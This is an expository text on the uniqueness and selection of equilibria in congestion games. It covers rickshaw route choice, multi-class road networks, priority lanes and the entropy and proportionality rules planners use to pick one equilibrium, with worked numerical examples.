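Suppose the city resurfaces route A and the cost of a trip falls from 10 to 9.8. The margin rises to 25.1, and A now pays 100.4 to each of its first 60 drivers. The only equilibrium has about 60.2 drivers on A and 19.8 on B, and serves 438 riders. If the surface wears out instead and the cost rises to 10.2, the only equilibrium has about 19.8 drivers on A and 60.2 on B, and serves 679 riders. Depending on its direction, a 2% change in one route's running costs moves the forecast to one end of the equilibrium set or the other. Exact ties may be rare, but a model with a near-tie gives a single answer that depends on differences too small to measure.

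A little willingness to queue also removes the continuum. Suppose riders mind being a minute early half as much as waiting a minute, and being a minute late twice as much, so that 1/E + 1/G = 2.5. If S is one minute on both routes, the unique equilibrium has 40 drivers on each. But with 60 on A and 20 on B, drivers on A earn 100 and drivers on B earn 101.4. This 1.4% gap gives drivers little reason to change routes, and they might not notice it.

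The equilibrium that a small S picks out also depends on how S compares across the two routes. Equal payoffs require

S_A (60 − x_A) = S_B (60 − x_B),

where x_A and x_B are the numbers of drivers on each route. If S on A is three times S on B, 50 drivers take A. If it is a third of S on B, 30 do. This remains true however small both values become, so the limit as S goes to zero can be any split strictly between the two ends of the equilibrium set. Traffic on the road has a similar effect. In an extension of the model, Jalota and Tsao let minibuses slow each other down, and since each extra vehicle then lengthens everyone's round trip, the payoff has no flat stretch while vehicles are still filling.

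Ties are likely to be more common than arbitrary numbers would produce, because people set fares by rules. In the example, both fares are half a unit of money per minute of the round trip, and both running costs are a sixth of a unit per minute. If fares and running costs are both proportional to journey time, p/L is the same on every route. A regulator who wants a simple and fair tariff could therefore create this equality. S could be zero because a drivers' association charged the most that riders would pay, which would leave riders with nothing to gain from riding.

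The tie is much larger when fares only just cover running costs, at c/F per rider, or 5 on route A and 2 on route B. These fares leave a margin of zero on every route, so drivers earn nothing wherever they go. Jalota and Tsao point out that every allocation is then an equilibrium, whatever the value of S. For example, all 80 drivers could work route A and leave the 600 people on route B with no service.

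If drivers stay on the same routes, raising fares never increases ridership, so a planner who wanted the most riders and could assign drivers to routes would choose the lowest fares. Slightly higher fares, set route by route, remove the tie while losing very few riders. Drivers would be unlikely to work for the zero margins that the lowest fares leave them, so those margins are best seen as a limit that a planner might approach.

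### Selfish choice and selection cause separate losses

Even a unique equilibrium can fall short of what a planner could achieve, because drivers who pursue their own earnings crowd onto lucrative routes and neglect others. For each objective, Jalota and Tsao measure this loss as the best total a planner directing the drivers could achieve, divided by the total in an equilibrium. The largest possible value of this ratio is the price of anarchy. If there are several equilibria, they use the worst one, so the ratio includes both the loss from selfish choice and the loss from reaching a bad equilibrium.

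The highest possible total driver profit is at most twice the equilibrium total. To prove this, let each driver earn π in equilibrium, and compare the equilibrium with the allocation that gives the highest total profit. Routes with at least as many drivers in equilibrium as in the best allocation earn at least as much in equilibrium, because extra drivers never reduce a route's total profit. Every other route has more drivers in the best allocation, and since payoffs never rise as drivers join, each of those drivers earns at most π. Together they earn at most π times the total number of drivers, which is the whole equilibrium profit. In the best allocation, each of the two groups of routes therefore earns at most the equilibrium total, which gives the factor of 2.

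For riders, the bound is 1 plus the ratio of the highest margin to the lowest, so margins of 25 and 10 give a bound of 3.5. The proof is similar but also converts profit into riders, and a given profit corresponds to more riders where the margin is low. If margins can differ without limit, the loss of riders can also be unlimited.

Both bounds can be nearly reached even when the equilibrium is unique. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a lucrative route, which brings in 10,000 in total and can be served by 10 drivers, and an ordinary one that pays 99 each to up to 90 drivers. All 100 choose the lucrative route, where each earns 100, and none would earn as much by switching. This is the only equilibrium, and no other route ties with the lucrative one. A planner would send 10 drivers to the lucrative route and 90 to the ordinary one, for a total of 18,910, or 1.89 times the equilibrium total.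 If the margin per rider is 25 on the lucrative route and 10 on the ordinary one, the equilibrium serves 400 riders and the planner's allocation serves 1,291, a ratio of 3.2.

Jalota and Tsao's worst case has the same structure, except that the ordinary route pays exactly 100. This tie creates no second equilibrium, because if a few drivers moved to the ordinary route, those still on the lucrative route would earn slightly more than 100, and the movers would want to return. The ratio approaches 2 as the number of drivers needed on the lucrative route shrinks towards zero.

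Every equilibrium pays drivers the same, so the choice among equilibria doesn't affect the loss of profit. It can affect how many riders are served, up to a limit. If D drivers each earn a positive profit π, the number of riders they carry is at least πD divided by the highest margin and at most πD divided by the lowest. The ratio of riders served in the best equilibrium to riders served in the worst is therefore at most the ratio of the highest margin to the lowest. With margins of 25 and 10, this limit is 2.5, and the two-route example reaches it when there are 60 drivers or fewer.

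With 80 drivers on A and B, selection causes the entire loss. A planner could serve at most 680 riders, which one equilibrium achieves, but another equilibrium serves only 440. With route C added, both crowding and selection reduce ridership. A planner could serve 800 riders by sending 20 drivers to C and 60 to B. In equilibrium 30 drivers take C, and total ridership ranges from 400 if the other 50 all choose A to 700 if they all choose B. Crowding on C therefore reduces ridership by 100 in every equilibrium, and selection can reduce it by up to 300 more. Total profit is 8,000 in all of these equilibria, compared with the 9,000 a planner could achieve, and crowding on C accounts for the whole difference.

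## Counterexamples in which equilibria differ in cost

In nearly all the examples so far, each driver's cost or earnings were the same in every equilibrium, so the choice among equilibria mattered only to other people, such as residents or passengers. That result assumes that travellers respond to traffic in the same way and that each road's cost depends only on its own traffic. Without those assumptions, the way one group breaks a tie can increase another group's travel time.

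Suppose a car takes 10 + x minutes on either of two parallel roads, where x is the number of units of traffic on that road. Ten units of lorries and four units of cars make the same trip, and speed limiters mean the lorries take 20 minutes on either road. If the lorries split evenly, the cars do too, each road carries seven units, and a car takes 17 minutes. If all the lorries take one road, all the cars take the other, and a car takes 14 minutes. Both are equilibria, and the lorries' travel time is the same in each, but the cars are three minutes faster in the second. Milchtaich points out more generally that when congestion affects some travellers but not others, no network layout guarantees unique costs.

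### Classes that feel congestion differently

Equilibria can differ in cost even when extra traffic slows everyone on every road. Milchtaich gives an example on the earlier A–B–C network, which has an upper and a lower link on each leg, with an added bypass straight from A to C. Multiplying his figures by seven to remove the fractions gives seven units of travellers in three classes, here called cars, vans and taxis. Each class can use the bypass or one route through B, and any other route costs it too much. In the costs below, x is the total traffic on the link across all classes.

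| Class | Units | First leg | Second leg | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3 | upper, 6 + 3x | upper, 3x | 6x |
| Vans | 2 | upper, 8x | lower, x | 6x |
| Taxis | 2 | lower, x | upper, 8x | 6x |

In one equilibrium, the cars take the bypass, while the vans and taxis go through B. The bypass carries three units and has a cost of 18. Each link through B carries two units, so the cost for a van is 16 + 2 = 18, and the cost for a taxi is also 18. A car going through B would have a cost of 12 + 6 = 18, so it has no reason to switch.

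In another equilibrium the groups swap places. The vans and taxis put four units on the bypass, which costs 24. The cars put three units on each upper link, and their cost is 15 + 9 = 24. A van that went back through B would have a cost of 8 × 3 = 24 on the upper link and zero on the empty lower one. Nobody can lower their cost by switching alone, and everyone's cost is a third higher than in the first equilibrium.

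The second equilibrium is worse because a car going through B uses both upper links, while a van or a taxi uses only one. With the cars in town, each upper link carries three units instead of two, which is enough to keep the vans and taxis out. The vans and taxis then crowd the bypass, which keeps the cars in town. Mixtures of the two patterns are also equilibria, so the common cost can be anything from 18 to 24.

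If the fixed cost is raised above 6, only the equilibrium at 18 remains. If it is lowered but stays positive, only the equilibrium at the other end of the range remains. Cutting it from 6.1 to 5.9 therefore raises the cars' cost from 18 to 23.9 and everyone else's to 24. Milchtaich presents this as a form of Braess's paradox, in which improving a road makes its users worse off.

The example also works without ties. If 8x becomes 8.7x, 6x becomes 6.5x and the fixed cost becomes 7.7, both patterns remain equilibria, with costs of about 19.5 and 26, and every traveller strictly prefers their current route. Small changes to the costs no longer remove either equilibrium. A rule for assigning indifferent travellers to routes can't choose between the two equilibria, because no traveller is indifferent.

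Strict monotonicity, which guaranteed unique link flows in the earlier proofs, fails here because the classes have different slopes. From the first equilibrium to the second, the upper link of the first leg gains three units of cars and loses two of vans, and its cost rises by 3 for a car and by 8 for a van. Multiplying each class's change in cost by its change in flow and adding the products gives 9 − 16 = −7 for this link. The sum over the whole network is zero, but strict monotonicity requires it to be positive. If a link's cost depends on its total traffic, such a negative term is possible whenever two classes have different slopes on the link. *Nash Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Multiple Populations and Origins-Destinations* (2024) proves uniqueness for several groups of travellers by imposing a positivity condition of this sort on the costs.

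Equal slopes are more common in planning models than these counterexamples may suggest. If all classes have the same travel time on each link and differ only in how many minutes a toll is worth to them, their costs differ by a fixed amount per link and, as noted earlier, each traveller's cost is unique. Different values of time therefore don't make equilibria differ in cost by themselves. That requires classes whose speeds respond differently to traffic, or whose running costs vary differently with speed.

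### Which networks guarantee unique costs

When all travellers share one origin and destination, Milchtaich proves that the network's layout determines whether such examples are possible. If the network is "nearly parallel" or a chain of nearly parallel networks, each traveller's cost is the same in every equilibrium for all strictly rising cost functions. On every other network, some strictly rising cost functions give some travellers different costs in different equilibria.

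A single road is nearly parallel, and so are two roads that meet only at the origin and the destination. Every other nearly parallel network consists of two such roads with any two points on them joined by any number of parallel roads. Joining the origin to the destination gives a set of parallel roads, and joining a point on one road to a point on the other gives the layout usually used to show Braess's paradox. Without its bypass, the A–B–C network is a chain of two parallel networks, so its costs are unique however much its users differ, but adding the bypass removes that guarantee.

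Every network that fails the test contains one of four small patterns. Two of them are the A–B–C network with a bypass, with or without an extra link between the two choices. The other two have two direct roads from origin to destination and a third road that splits into two alternatives for part of its length, at the start in one pattern and at the end in the other. Any city's street map contains these patterns many times over, so uniqueness in a city has to come from the cost functions.

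The layout also affects who gains from the choice of equilibrium. In the patterns with two direct roads, each route has a link that no other route uses, and Milchtaich shows that no equilibrium on such a network can be worse for everyone than another. In his example, the costs of the three classes are 3.41, 0.77 and 2.46 in one equilibrium and 3.08, 0.88 and 3.02 in the other. The average cost is 2.10 in the first equilibrium and 2.22 in the second, so a planner who picks the one with the lower average leaves the first class worse off than it would be in the other.

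The classification treats every road as open in both directions, with a very high cost on any direction that drivers can't use. It is no longer exact if a road's direction is part of the layout. Milchtaich gives a one-way network that is not on his list but whose equilibrium costs are always unique.

### What "generic" uniqueness excludes

Even when costs are unique, equilibria can differ in which class uses which road. On parallel roads, by Milchtaich's 2000 theorem mentioned earlier, uniqueness is "generic" in the sense that such differences occur only in exceptional games, and some arbitrarily small change to the costs leaves a single equilibrium. With a finite number of classes, the change can be chosen so that the equilibrium stays unique under any further change that is small enough.

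This excludes the coincidence in which two classes are indifferent between the same two roads at once, which requires two separate equations to have the same solution. In the earlier example, six units of cars and four of lorries choose between road A, costing 10 + x, and road B, costing 14 + x. Both classes are indifferent when A carries seven units, so they can swap roads. If the lorries' costs are instead 10 + 2x and 16 + 2x, they are indifferent when A carries 6.5 units, while the cars are still indifferent at seven, so both classes can't be indifferent at once. In the only equilibrium, all the cars and half a unit of lorries take A, and the other 3.5 units of lorries take B.

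In 2005 Milchtaich extended the result to networks. With a single origin and destination, the mix of classes on each link is generically unique exactly when the network is nearly parallel or a chain of nearly parallel networks. Exceptions are rare among all possible cost functions, but they can still arise in practice because modellers don't choose cost functions at random. A model that gives cars and lorries the same travel times and charges, for example, is an exception.

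### Trips between several places

Milchtaich suggested handling several origins and destinations by connecting all the origins to one artificial origin and all the destinations to one artificial destination. If the enlarged network guarantees uniqueness, so does the original, but the converse is false. Meunier and Pradeau (2012), in *The Uniqueness Property for Networks with Several Origin-Destination Pairs*, studied the problem directly and solved it completely for ring roads.

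On a ring, every traveller has two routes, clockwise and anticlockwise. Meunier and Pradeau prove that link flows are unique for all strictly increasing cost functions if and only if no stretch of the ring, taken in one direction, lies on the routes of more than two origin-destination pairs. This condition always holds with one or two pairs. It never holds with five or more, because each pair has exactly one route along any given stretch, in one direction or the other, so at least three of the routes run in the same direction.

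Their uniqueness proof is by contradiction. Suppose the ring has two equilibria and one pair's clockwise traffic is higher in the second than in the first. Leaving aside ties, the travellers who switched must have done so because some stretch that matters to them changed in their favour. At most one other pair shares that stretch, so that pair must have shifted the opposite way by a larger amount. The same argument then requires a third pair with a still larger shift, and so on without end, which is impossible because there are only finitely many pairs.

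The argument fails once three routes share a stretch. Meunier and Pradeau give an example with only two classes on a triangle of towns U, V and W. One class has 1.5 units going from U to V. The other has one unit going from U to W and one from W to V.

| Road, in direction of travel | Cost to the first class | Cost to the second class |
|---|---|---|
| U to V | 24x + 7 | x + 26 |
| U to W | x | 22x |
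| W to V | x + 48 | 22x |
| W to U and V to W | not used | x |

If everyone drives straight to their destination, the travel cost is 24 × 1.5 + 7 = 43 for the first class and 22 for the second. Switching to the route through the third town would raise these costs to 50 and 27.5. If everyone instead goes through the third town, the costs are 1.5 + 49.5 = 51 and 28 + 1 = 29, and switching to the direct roads would raise them to 55 and 33. Both patterns are therefore strict equilibria, and the one with detours is worse for everyone. On other rings, the same construction usually produces two equilibria, neither of which is better for everyone.

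Two classes are also enough for equilibria to differ in cost when there is a single origin and destination. Meunier and Pradeau describe a network of four junctions, each joined to all the others, in which one class has a cost of 27 in one equilibrium and 21 in another, while the second class has costs of 14 and 12 respectively.

A network is safe for every choice of origins and destinations only if it has no ring of three or more junctions, which leaves only networks shaped like trees, with parallel roads allowed between neighbouring junctions. This rules out guarantees for practically every town, but it doesn't show that multiple costs are common. The triangle example requires one class to be 24 times as sensitive as the other to traffic on the same road, which is hard to imagine for real vehicles.

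### Paying for priority

Identical travellers can also face different costs in different equilibria, if a road sells priority. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, let every traveller on a link choose between regular service and a priority service that costs a fee ω. Priority users pass through first, so regular users can't delay them, while regular users wait for both groups. A traveller who passes after x units of others takes ax + b, and the model assigns each group the average over its members. With v units of priority users and r units of regular users, the costs are

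priority: ½av + b + ω,

regular: av + ½ar + b.

Priority saves ½a(v + r) in time, which depends only on total traffic. If the fee is larger than the saving, nobody pays it, and if it is smaller, everybody does. At a total flow of 2ω/a, the fee equals the saving and any split is an equilibrium. Each purchase delays the other users, so every traveller's cost rises with the number who buy, from ω + b if nobody does to 2ω + b if everybody does.

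For example, let six units use a link with a = 2 and b = 10, and set the fee at 6. If nobody buys priority, everyone's cost is 16. If everyone buys it, nobody gets ahead and everyone's cost is 22, including the fee. Average travel time is 16 in both cases. Li, Skopalik and Uetz prove in general that the time taken on each link and the total travel time are the same in every equilibrium, so the costs differ only by the fees. Returning the fees would undo the harm, but an operator who kept them would have a strong interest in which equilibrium occurred.

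Li, Skopalik and Uetz show that a fee of ½af* on each link, where f* is the link's flow in the pattern with the least total travel time, makes every equilibrium reproduce that pattern. This fee also makes the flow on every link exactly 2ω/a, so such a flow need not be a rare coincidence. In the ten-unit example with costs 10 + x and 14 + x, the best pattern puts six units on A and four on B, and the fees are 6 and 4. A traveller's cost is 16 plus the number of units buying priority on A, or 18 plus the number buying it on B. Any numbers of priority buyers that make these two costs equal give an equilibrium, so the common cost can be anywhere from 18 to 22 and the revenue anywhere from 12 to 52. Total travel time is 168 in every case, so a planner who looked only at that total would miss the differences in cost.

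Setting one fee for all links avoids most of these ties but gives up the guarantee. In the worst networks that Li, Skopalik and Uetz construct, the best single fee leaves total travel time close to 4/3 of the minimum.

### Players who control many vehicles

A haulage company that routes hundreds of lorries, unlike hundreds of independent drivers, takes account of the delay that its lorries cause one another. Game theorists call this an atomic splittable game, in which each player is large but can divide its traffic among routes. If a player has y units of traffic on a link with total flow x and delay t(x), sending a little more there raises the player's total delay at the rate t(x) + y t′(x), where t′ is the slope of t. An independent driver considers only t(x). Two companies with different amounts of traffic on a road therefore weigh congestion there differently, even if they face the same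 delay.

Richman and Shimkin (2007), in *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing with Atomic Users*, allowed each player its own cost functions and found that uniqueness is guaranteed on exactly Milchtaich's nearly parallel networks and chains of them. They also show how to represent classes of small drivers as large players under slightly relaxed conditions, which explains why their networks match Milchtaich's.

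In 2009, *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, by Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, settled an open question by giving examples in which equilibria differ even though all players face the same delays. The smaller example has two players, with about 1,425 and 285 units of traffic, on four junctions, each joined to all the others. Each delay function is a straight line or two straight lines that meet at a bend, and the two equilibria lie on opposite sides of the bends. The differences in cost are too small to notice in practice. The published flows and delays give the larger player an average delay of 1,033.1 in one equilibrium and 1,033.0 in the other, and the smaller player 958.9 and 955.7.

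Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with two players, the equilibrium is unique for all the usual delay functions on any network that doesn't contain that four-junction pattern. With more than two types of player, the guarantee covers only nearly parallel networks joined end to end or in a tree. They also cite an earlier result that the equilibrium is unique on any network if every delay function is a polynomial of degree three or less. That result doesn't cover the Bureau of Public Roads formula, which has degree four.

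Another line of work restricts how players can divide their traffic. In a polymatroid game, each player spreads a fixed total over the available resources, subject to limits on how much any group of resources can take, which grow more slowly as the group gets larger. Parallel roads with caps on each are a simple case. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) fills a gap in the uniqueness results of Harks and Timmermans (2018) by proving that all these games have a unique equilibrium, even if each player has its own strictly increasing, convex costs. Routes through a general road network don't have this structure, so the proof doesn't extend to the four-junction example.

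## Choosing an equilibrium by a ranking or a second objective

A selection rule specifies one equilibrium for each combination of network, demand and prices. The planner should fix the rule in advance, because choosing again for each forecast would bring back the problem of the repainted signs.

Many selection rules rank either routes or whole equilibria. A route ranking is a fixed order of routes, and indifferent drivers fill the higher-ranked route first, as far as equilibrium allows. An equilibrium ranking orders equilibria by a second objective, such as the number of passengers carried, and the rule selects the top one.

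### Filling routes in a fixed order

In the earlier example, 80 rickshaw drivers earn the same on routes A and B as long as neither route has more than 60 of them. If A ranks first, 60 drivers work on A and 20 on B, and the system serves 440 riders. If B ranks first, 20 drivers work on A and 60 on B, and the system serves 680. A planner could also divide the drivers equally wherever equilibrium allows it, which here would serve 560 riders.

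The rule also determines how many extra riders the model forecasts if the city licenses five more drivers.

| Rule | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Riders with 80 drivers | Riders with 85 drivers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 60 | 20 | 440 | 490 | 50 |
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 560 | 595 | 35 |
| B first | 20 | 60 | 680 | 700 | 20 |

If A ranks first, A is already full, so all five new drivers work on B and carry 10 riders each. If B ranks first, they all work on A and carry 4 each. A planner without a rule might compare the A-first equilibrium for 80 drivers with the B-first equilibrium for 85 and conclude that adding five drivers brings in 260 riders.

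The general rule for applying a route ranking is to keep the equilibria with the most traffic on the first route, then, among those, the ones with the most traffic on the second route, and so on down the list until only one is left.

When the equilibria form a polytope, this procedure always ends at a corner, a point that doesn't lie midway between two other equilibria. Suppose the selected equilibrium h were midway between g and g′. Neither g nor g′ can have more traffic on the first route than h, which has the most possible. Since h is their average, both must have exactly as much. The same argument then applies to the second route and every later one, so g and g′ both equal h. In the 80-driver case the corners are the two ends of the range, with 20 or 60 drivers on A, so no route ranking can select the equal split.

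On a road network, it also matters whether the modeller fills the highest-ranked routes first or empties the lowest-ranked routes first. In the A–B–C network, 60 travellers choose an upper or a lower link on each of two legs, and the upper-upper route can carry anything from 10 to 30 of them. If the modeller ranks the routes upper-upper, upper-lower, lower-upper, lower-lower, filling from the top gives flows of 30, 0, 10 and 20, in that order, while emptying from the bottom gives 10, 20, 30 and 0. These are opposite ends of the equilibrium set, because every shift that adds traffic to upper-upper also adds it to lower-lower. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, describe a rule of the emptying kind, which minimises the load on one resource, then on the next, and so on. When identical drivers choose among parallel routes, as in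 the 80-driver case, filling and emptying give the same result.

If there are several origin-destination pairs, the planner must also put the pairs in order. In the earlier river example, 500 trips go from P to Q and 500 from R to S, and each crosses one of two identical bridges. Suppose the planner ranks the north bridge above the south bridge for everyone. Only 500 trips can use the north bridge in equilibrium, and the ranking doesn't determine which 500. If the trips from P to Q choose first, they all go north and the trips from R to S go south, and the reverse order swaps them.

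A ranking also has to order the vehicle classes. In the ten-unit example with six units of cars and four of lorries, road A carries seven units and road B three. If lorries are assigned to A first, B carries only cars, and if cars are assigned to A first, B carries only lorries. A city model has so many origin-destination pairs that a planner would struggle to justify ranking one district's commuters ahead of another's at every bridge.

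### Scoring whole equilibria

An equilibrium ranking gives each equilibrium a score and selects the highest. For example, scoring by the number of riders selects the B-first equilibrium, which has 680 riders. Jalota and Tsao's assumption that indifferent passengers ride whenever there is room is a ranking of this kind. Assuming the best or worst equilibrium for a planner is also a ranking.

Several equilibria can tie for the best score. If the two routes had equal margins, for example, every equilibrium would serve the same number of riders.

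A strictly concave score (the negative of a strictly convex one) avoids such draws when the equilibria form a polytope. If two different equilibria shared the top score, the equilibrium midway between them would score higher, by the same midpoint argument that showed link flows are unique. Li and colleagues credit Lu and Nie (2010) with showing that maximising a suitable function of the route flows produces a ranking of equilibria.

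The argument fails if the midpoint of two equilibria isn't an equilibrium, which can happen when classes respond differently to congestion. In Meunier and Pradeau's triangle of towns, for example, it is an equilibrium for everyone to drive straight to their destination, and also for everyone to go through the third town. If half of each class went each way, the first class would face a cost of 49 on the direct road and 50.5 on the detour, so some of its travellers on the detour would switch. On such a network, even a strictly concave score could be highest at two equilibria.

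Many strictly concave scores exist, and they select different equilibria. In a modified version of the river example, 800 trips go from P to Q and 200 from R to S, and the crossing takes 10 + x/100 minutes by the north bridge and 12 + x/100 by the south. In equilibrium, 600 trips use the north bridge, 400 use the south, and every crossing takes 16 minutes. Between 400 and 600 of the trips from P to Q may use the north bridge. Maximizing minus the sum of the squared route flows, a strictly concave score, puts 450 of the 800 trips from P to Q on the north bridge and 150 of the 200 from R to S, or 56% of one group and 75% of the other. Maximizing entropy, another strictly concave score, puts 480 and 120 there, which is 60% of each group.

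Li and colleagues conclude that a ranking makes forecasts consistent, but the modeller must still justify the objective. They see hardly any good reason to prefer one objective to another, except for entropy.

### Maximum entropy

The argument for entropy starts from the number of ways individual drivers could produce a given pattern of traffic. *Dealing with path flow nonuniqueness*, a set of university lecture slides, introduces it with drivers who choose at random between two equally good routes. With ten drivers, there is only one way for all of them to take the left-hand route, but there are 252 ways for exactly half of them to take it.

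If d drivers choose among several routes, the number of assignments that put h₁ drivers on the first route, h₂ on the second and so on is

d! / (h₁! h₂! h₃! …).

The maximum-entropy equilibrium is the one for which this number is largest. Its logarithm is easier to handle and is largest at the same point. Stirling's approximation replaces log n! with n log n − n, which is accurate for large n. The terms in −n cancel because the route flows add up to d, and what remains is

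−Σᵣ hᵣ log(hᵣ/d).

With several origin-destination pairs, the numbers of assignments multiply, so their logarithms add. The full objective is

E(h) = −Σₖ Σᵣ hᵣ log(hᵣ/dₖ),

where the inner sum runs over the routes that serve pair k. E is strictly concave, so exactly one equilibrium route flow maximises it. As Cominetti and colleagues note, Rossi, McNeil and Hendrickson used entropy in 1989 to select one of the many route flows behind an equilibrium.

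Some flows arise from far more assignments than others. In the A–B–C network, the flows 20, 10, 20 and 10 maximise entropy, and about 30 million times as many assignments produce them as produce 30, 0, 10 and 20. With two identical bridges and 500 trips in each group, only one assignment sends everyone from P to Q by the south bridge and everyone from R to S by the north, while the number of assignments that split both groups evenly has 299 digits.

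With 80 drivers on routes A and B, maximizing entropy selects 40 drivers on each route and 560 riders. About 30,000 times as many assignments produce this split as produce 60 on A and 20 on B. But other splits near it are also plausible. If every driver chose by tossing a coin, exactly 40 would choose A about 9% of the time, and 35 to 45 would choose A about 78% of the time, giving 530 to 590 riders. The corner equilibria at 440 and 680 riders would be very unlikely.

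The same calculation applies to vehicle classes. With six units of cars and four of lorries, maximising entropy puts 70% of each class on road A, because A carries 70% of the traffic. Residents of road B could then expect 1.2 units of lorries, between the zero and three that the two class rankings give.

For this count, the slides assume that drivers perceive equally fast routes as identical and choose among them independently, so every assignment is equally likely. The method then considers only the assignments that produce an equilibrium. In the ten-unit example with travel times 10 + x and 14 + x, independent coin tosses would put about five units on each road, but equilibrium requires seven and three. The count therefore applies only to what remains undetermined once the equilibrium split is fixed.

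Li and colleagues describe the reasoning for choosing the maximum-entropy equilibrium as claiming maximum ignorance beyond what the modeller firmly knows, a principle also used in statistical mechanics and information theory. They add that this reasoning lacks a solid basis in how individuals choose routes, and they propose a learning process that can lead travellers to that equilibrium.

### Proportionality

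Maximising entropy has a consequence that a traffic engineer can check on the road. Moving a small amount of traffic ε from route r to route s of the same pair changes E by about ε(log hᵣ − log hₛ). In the river example, move ε of the trips from P to Q off the north bridge onto the south bridge, and ε of the trips from R to S the other way. The traffic on each bridge stays the same, so the new pattern is still an equilibrium. At the maximum of E, the total change from these two moves must be zero, which gives

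(P–Q trips north) / (P–Q trips south) = (R–S trips north) / (R–S trips south).

This is the proportionality condition, under which travellers choosing between the same two equal-cost segments split in the same ratio, whatever their origin or destination. Li and colleagues credit the observation to Bar-Gera and Boyce (1999). In the slides' example, three origins send 25, 15 and 60 vehicles over two segments, which carry 80 and 20 vehicles in total. The origins at first split their traffic 15 to 10, 15 to 0 and 50 to 10. Proportionality requires each origin to send four-fifths of its traffic over the first segment, so the splits become 20 to 5, 12 to 3 and 48 to 12. The segment totals do not change.

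The slides also derive the general form of the solution. Each link a has a positive factor sₐ, each pair k has a constant Kₖ, and the flow on a route is Kₖ times the factors of its links. In the A–B–C network, if the upper link of the second leg has a factor of 2, the other three links have a factor of 1, and K = 10, the route flows are 20, 10, 20 and 10. If two routes serve the same pair, K and the factors of any shared links cancel from the ratio of their flows, so the ratio depends only on the links that differ and not on the pair.

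Since every factor is positive, every route that carries traffic in some equilibrium also carries traffic in the maximum-entropy equilibrium. A route ranking often leaves some of these routes empty, because it selects a corner of the set of equilibria.

Proportionality doesn't guarantee maximum entropy. Suppose there are three identical bridges and three groups of 100 travellers, and one bridge is much too far away for each group. Group X chooses between bridges 1 and 2, group Y between 2 and 3, and group Z between 3 and 1. In equilibrium, each bridge carries 100 travellers. If u members of X use bridge 1, the other 100 − u use bridge 2, so u members of Y must use bridge 2 and u members of Z must use bridge 3 to keep the loads equal. Every u from 0 to 100 gives an equilibrium.

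No two groups choose between the same two bridges, so the simple proportionality condition has nothing to compare and every one of these equilibria satisfies it. Entropy, however, is highest only at u = 50. Moving a traveller of X from bridge 1 to 2, one of Y from 2 to 3 and one of Z from 3 to 1 leaves all the loads unchanged. At the maximum of E, this three-way exchange must leave entropy unchanged as well, which gives

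(X on 1 / X on 2) × (Y on 2 / Y on 3) × (Z on 3 / Z on 1) = 1.

At u = 60, the left-hand side is 1.5³, or about 3.4, so that equilibrium doesn't maximise entropy.

Li and colleagues credit Bar-Gera (2006) with finding that simple proportionality is insufficient, and Borchers and colleagues with the higher-order conditions that close the gap. They add that enforcing these conditions makes the rule harder to interpret as behaviour and to compute on large networks. The gap may be small in practice. According to the slides, the route flows on Chicago's regional network can vary in about 90 million independent ways at equilibrium, and simple proportionality reduces that number to 91.

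### Loads that never fall as demand grows

A planner might also want a rule that never forecasts fewer drivers on a route merely because more drivers have joined the system. Without a rule, this can happen. With 80 drivers, 60 on A and 20 on B is an equilibrium, and with 85 drivers, 25 on A and 60 on B is also an equilibrium. If the forecast went from the first to the second, adding five drivers would appear to reduce the number on A by 35.

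Cominetti and colleagues prove that a selection without such reversals always exists in singleton congestion games, where each traveller uses only one resource, such as one of several parallel roads. Groups of travellers may differ in which resources they can use. Costs must be continuous and never fall as the load rises, though they may stay flat in places. The 80-driver case meets these conditions if a driver's cost is 100 minus the driver's earnings.

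If every resource's cost strictly rises with its load, the equilibrium loads are unique, and a slight increase in one group's demand doesn't lower any of them. A small enough increase can affect only resources that cost the same as the ones the group was already using. If the load on one of these fell, then because total traffic grew, some travellers would be on a resource whose load rose even though they could use one whose load did not. The two resources cost the same before the increase, so the first would now cost more than the second. Those travellers would switch, so the new pattern would not be an equilibrium.

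If some costs are flat, we can add a small charge of 2εx to the cost of each resource with load x. Every cost then strictly increases with load, so by the result just proved, no load falls as demand grows. As ε shrinks to zero, the loads approach the equilibrium of the original game with the smallest sum of squared loads, so no load in that equilibrium falls as demand grows either. For the 80 drivers, this rule puts 40 on each route, and as more drivers join, each route gets half of them until both are full.

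Cominetti and colleagues show that small charges other than the one that gives the sum of squares also work, as long as the charge on each resource depends only on its own load and strictly rises with it. One such charge leads to the maximum-entropy loads. Their rule that empties resources one by one also has this form, with a much smaller charge on each successive resource. Route rankings, entropy and equal shares can therefore all pass this test on parallel routes. The test rules out inconsistent choices but doesn't determine which of the three to use.

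No rule can guarantee the property on a general road network, because the load on a road can fall when demand rises, even if the equilibrium is unique. Cominetti and colleagues give an example with three towns. The roads from a to b and from b to c each cost x, and the direct road from a to c costs 90 + x. Demand is 1 unit from a to b, 100 from b to c and 20 from a to c. Of the 20 units from a to c, 3 go through b, so the road from b to c carries 103 units. If the demand from a to b rises to 4, the road from a to b becomes slower, one unit of the through traffic moves to the direct road, and the load from b to c falls to 102. The guarantee extends to games that combine singleton games in series and in parallel.

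### What could justify an order of routes

A route ranking is arbitrary unless something outside the model explains why drivers would follow the order. A drivers' association might send rickshaws to A until it is full, or most drivers might live near A and go to B only when they would earn less by staying. A very small difference in pay could also lead drivers to fill A first. Ranking A first at the exact tie gives nearly the same forecast as the earlier 2% cut in A's running costs, so the ranking is in effect a guess about which route has a tiny advantage that the model leaves out.

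Under any rule, the forecast jumps by about 240 riders as the cost of a trip on A passes through the tie. If A ranks first, the whole jump comes when the cost rises above the tie. If the rule divides drivers equally, the forecast jumps by about 120 when the cost reaches the tie and by about 120 again when it passes it, so the forecast at the tie matches neither of the nearby forecasts. Ranking A first is therefore better supported than an equal split if a planner knows that drivers slightly prefer A. If the planner doesn't know which route they prefer, choosing between A first and B first is a guess that changes the forecast at the tie by about 240 riders.

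Jalota and Tsao's rule for passengers passes this kind of test. If the minibus were slightly better than walking, enough people would want to ride to fill every vehicle. As that advantage shrinks to zero, ridership approaches the level their rule selects. Real passengers might well have this slight preference for the minibus, which supports the rule, at least if fares are slightly below the most they would pay.

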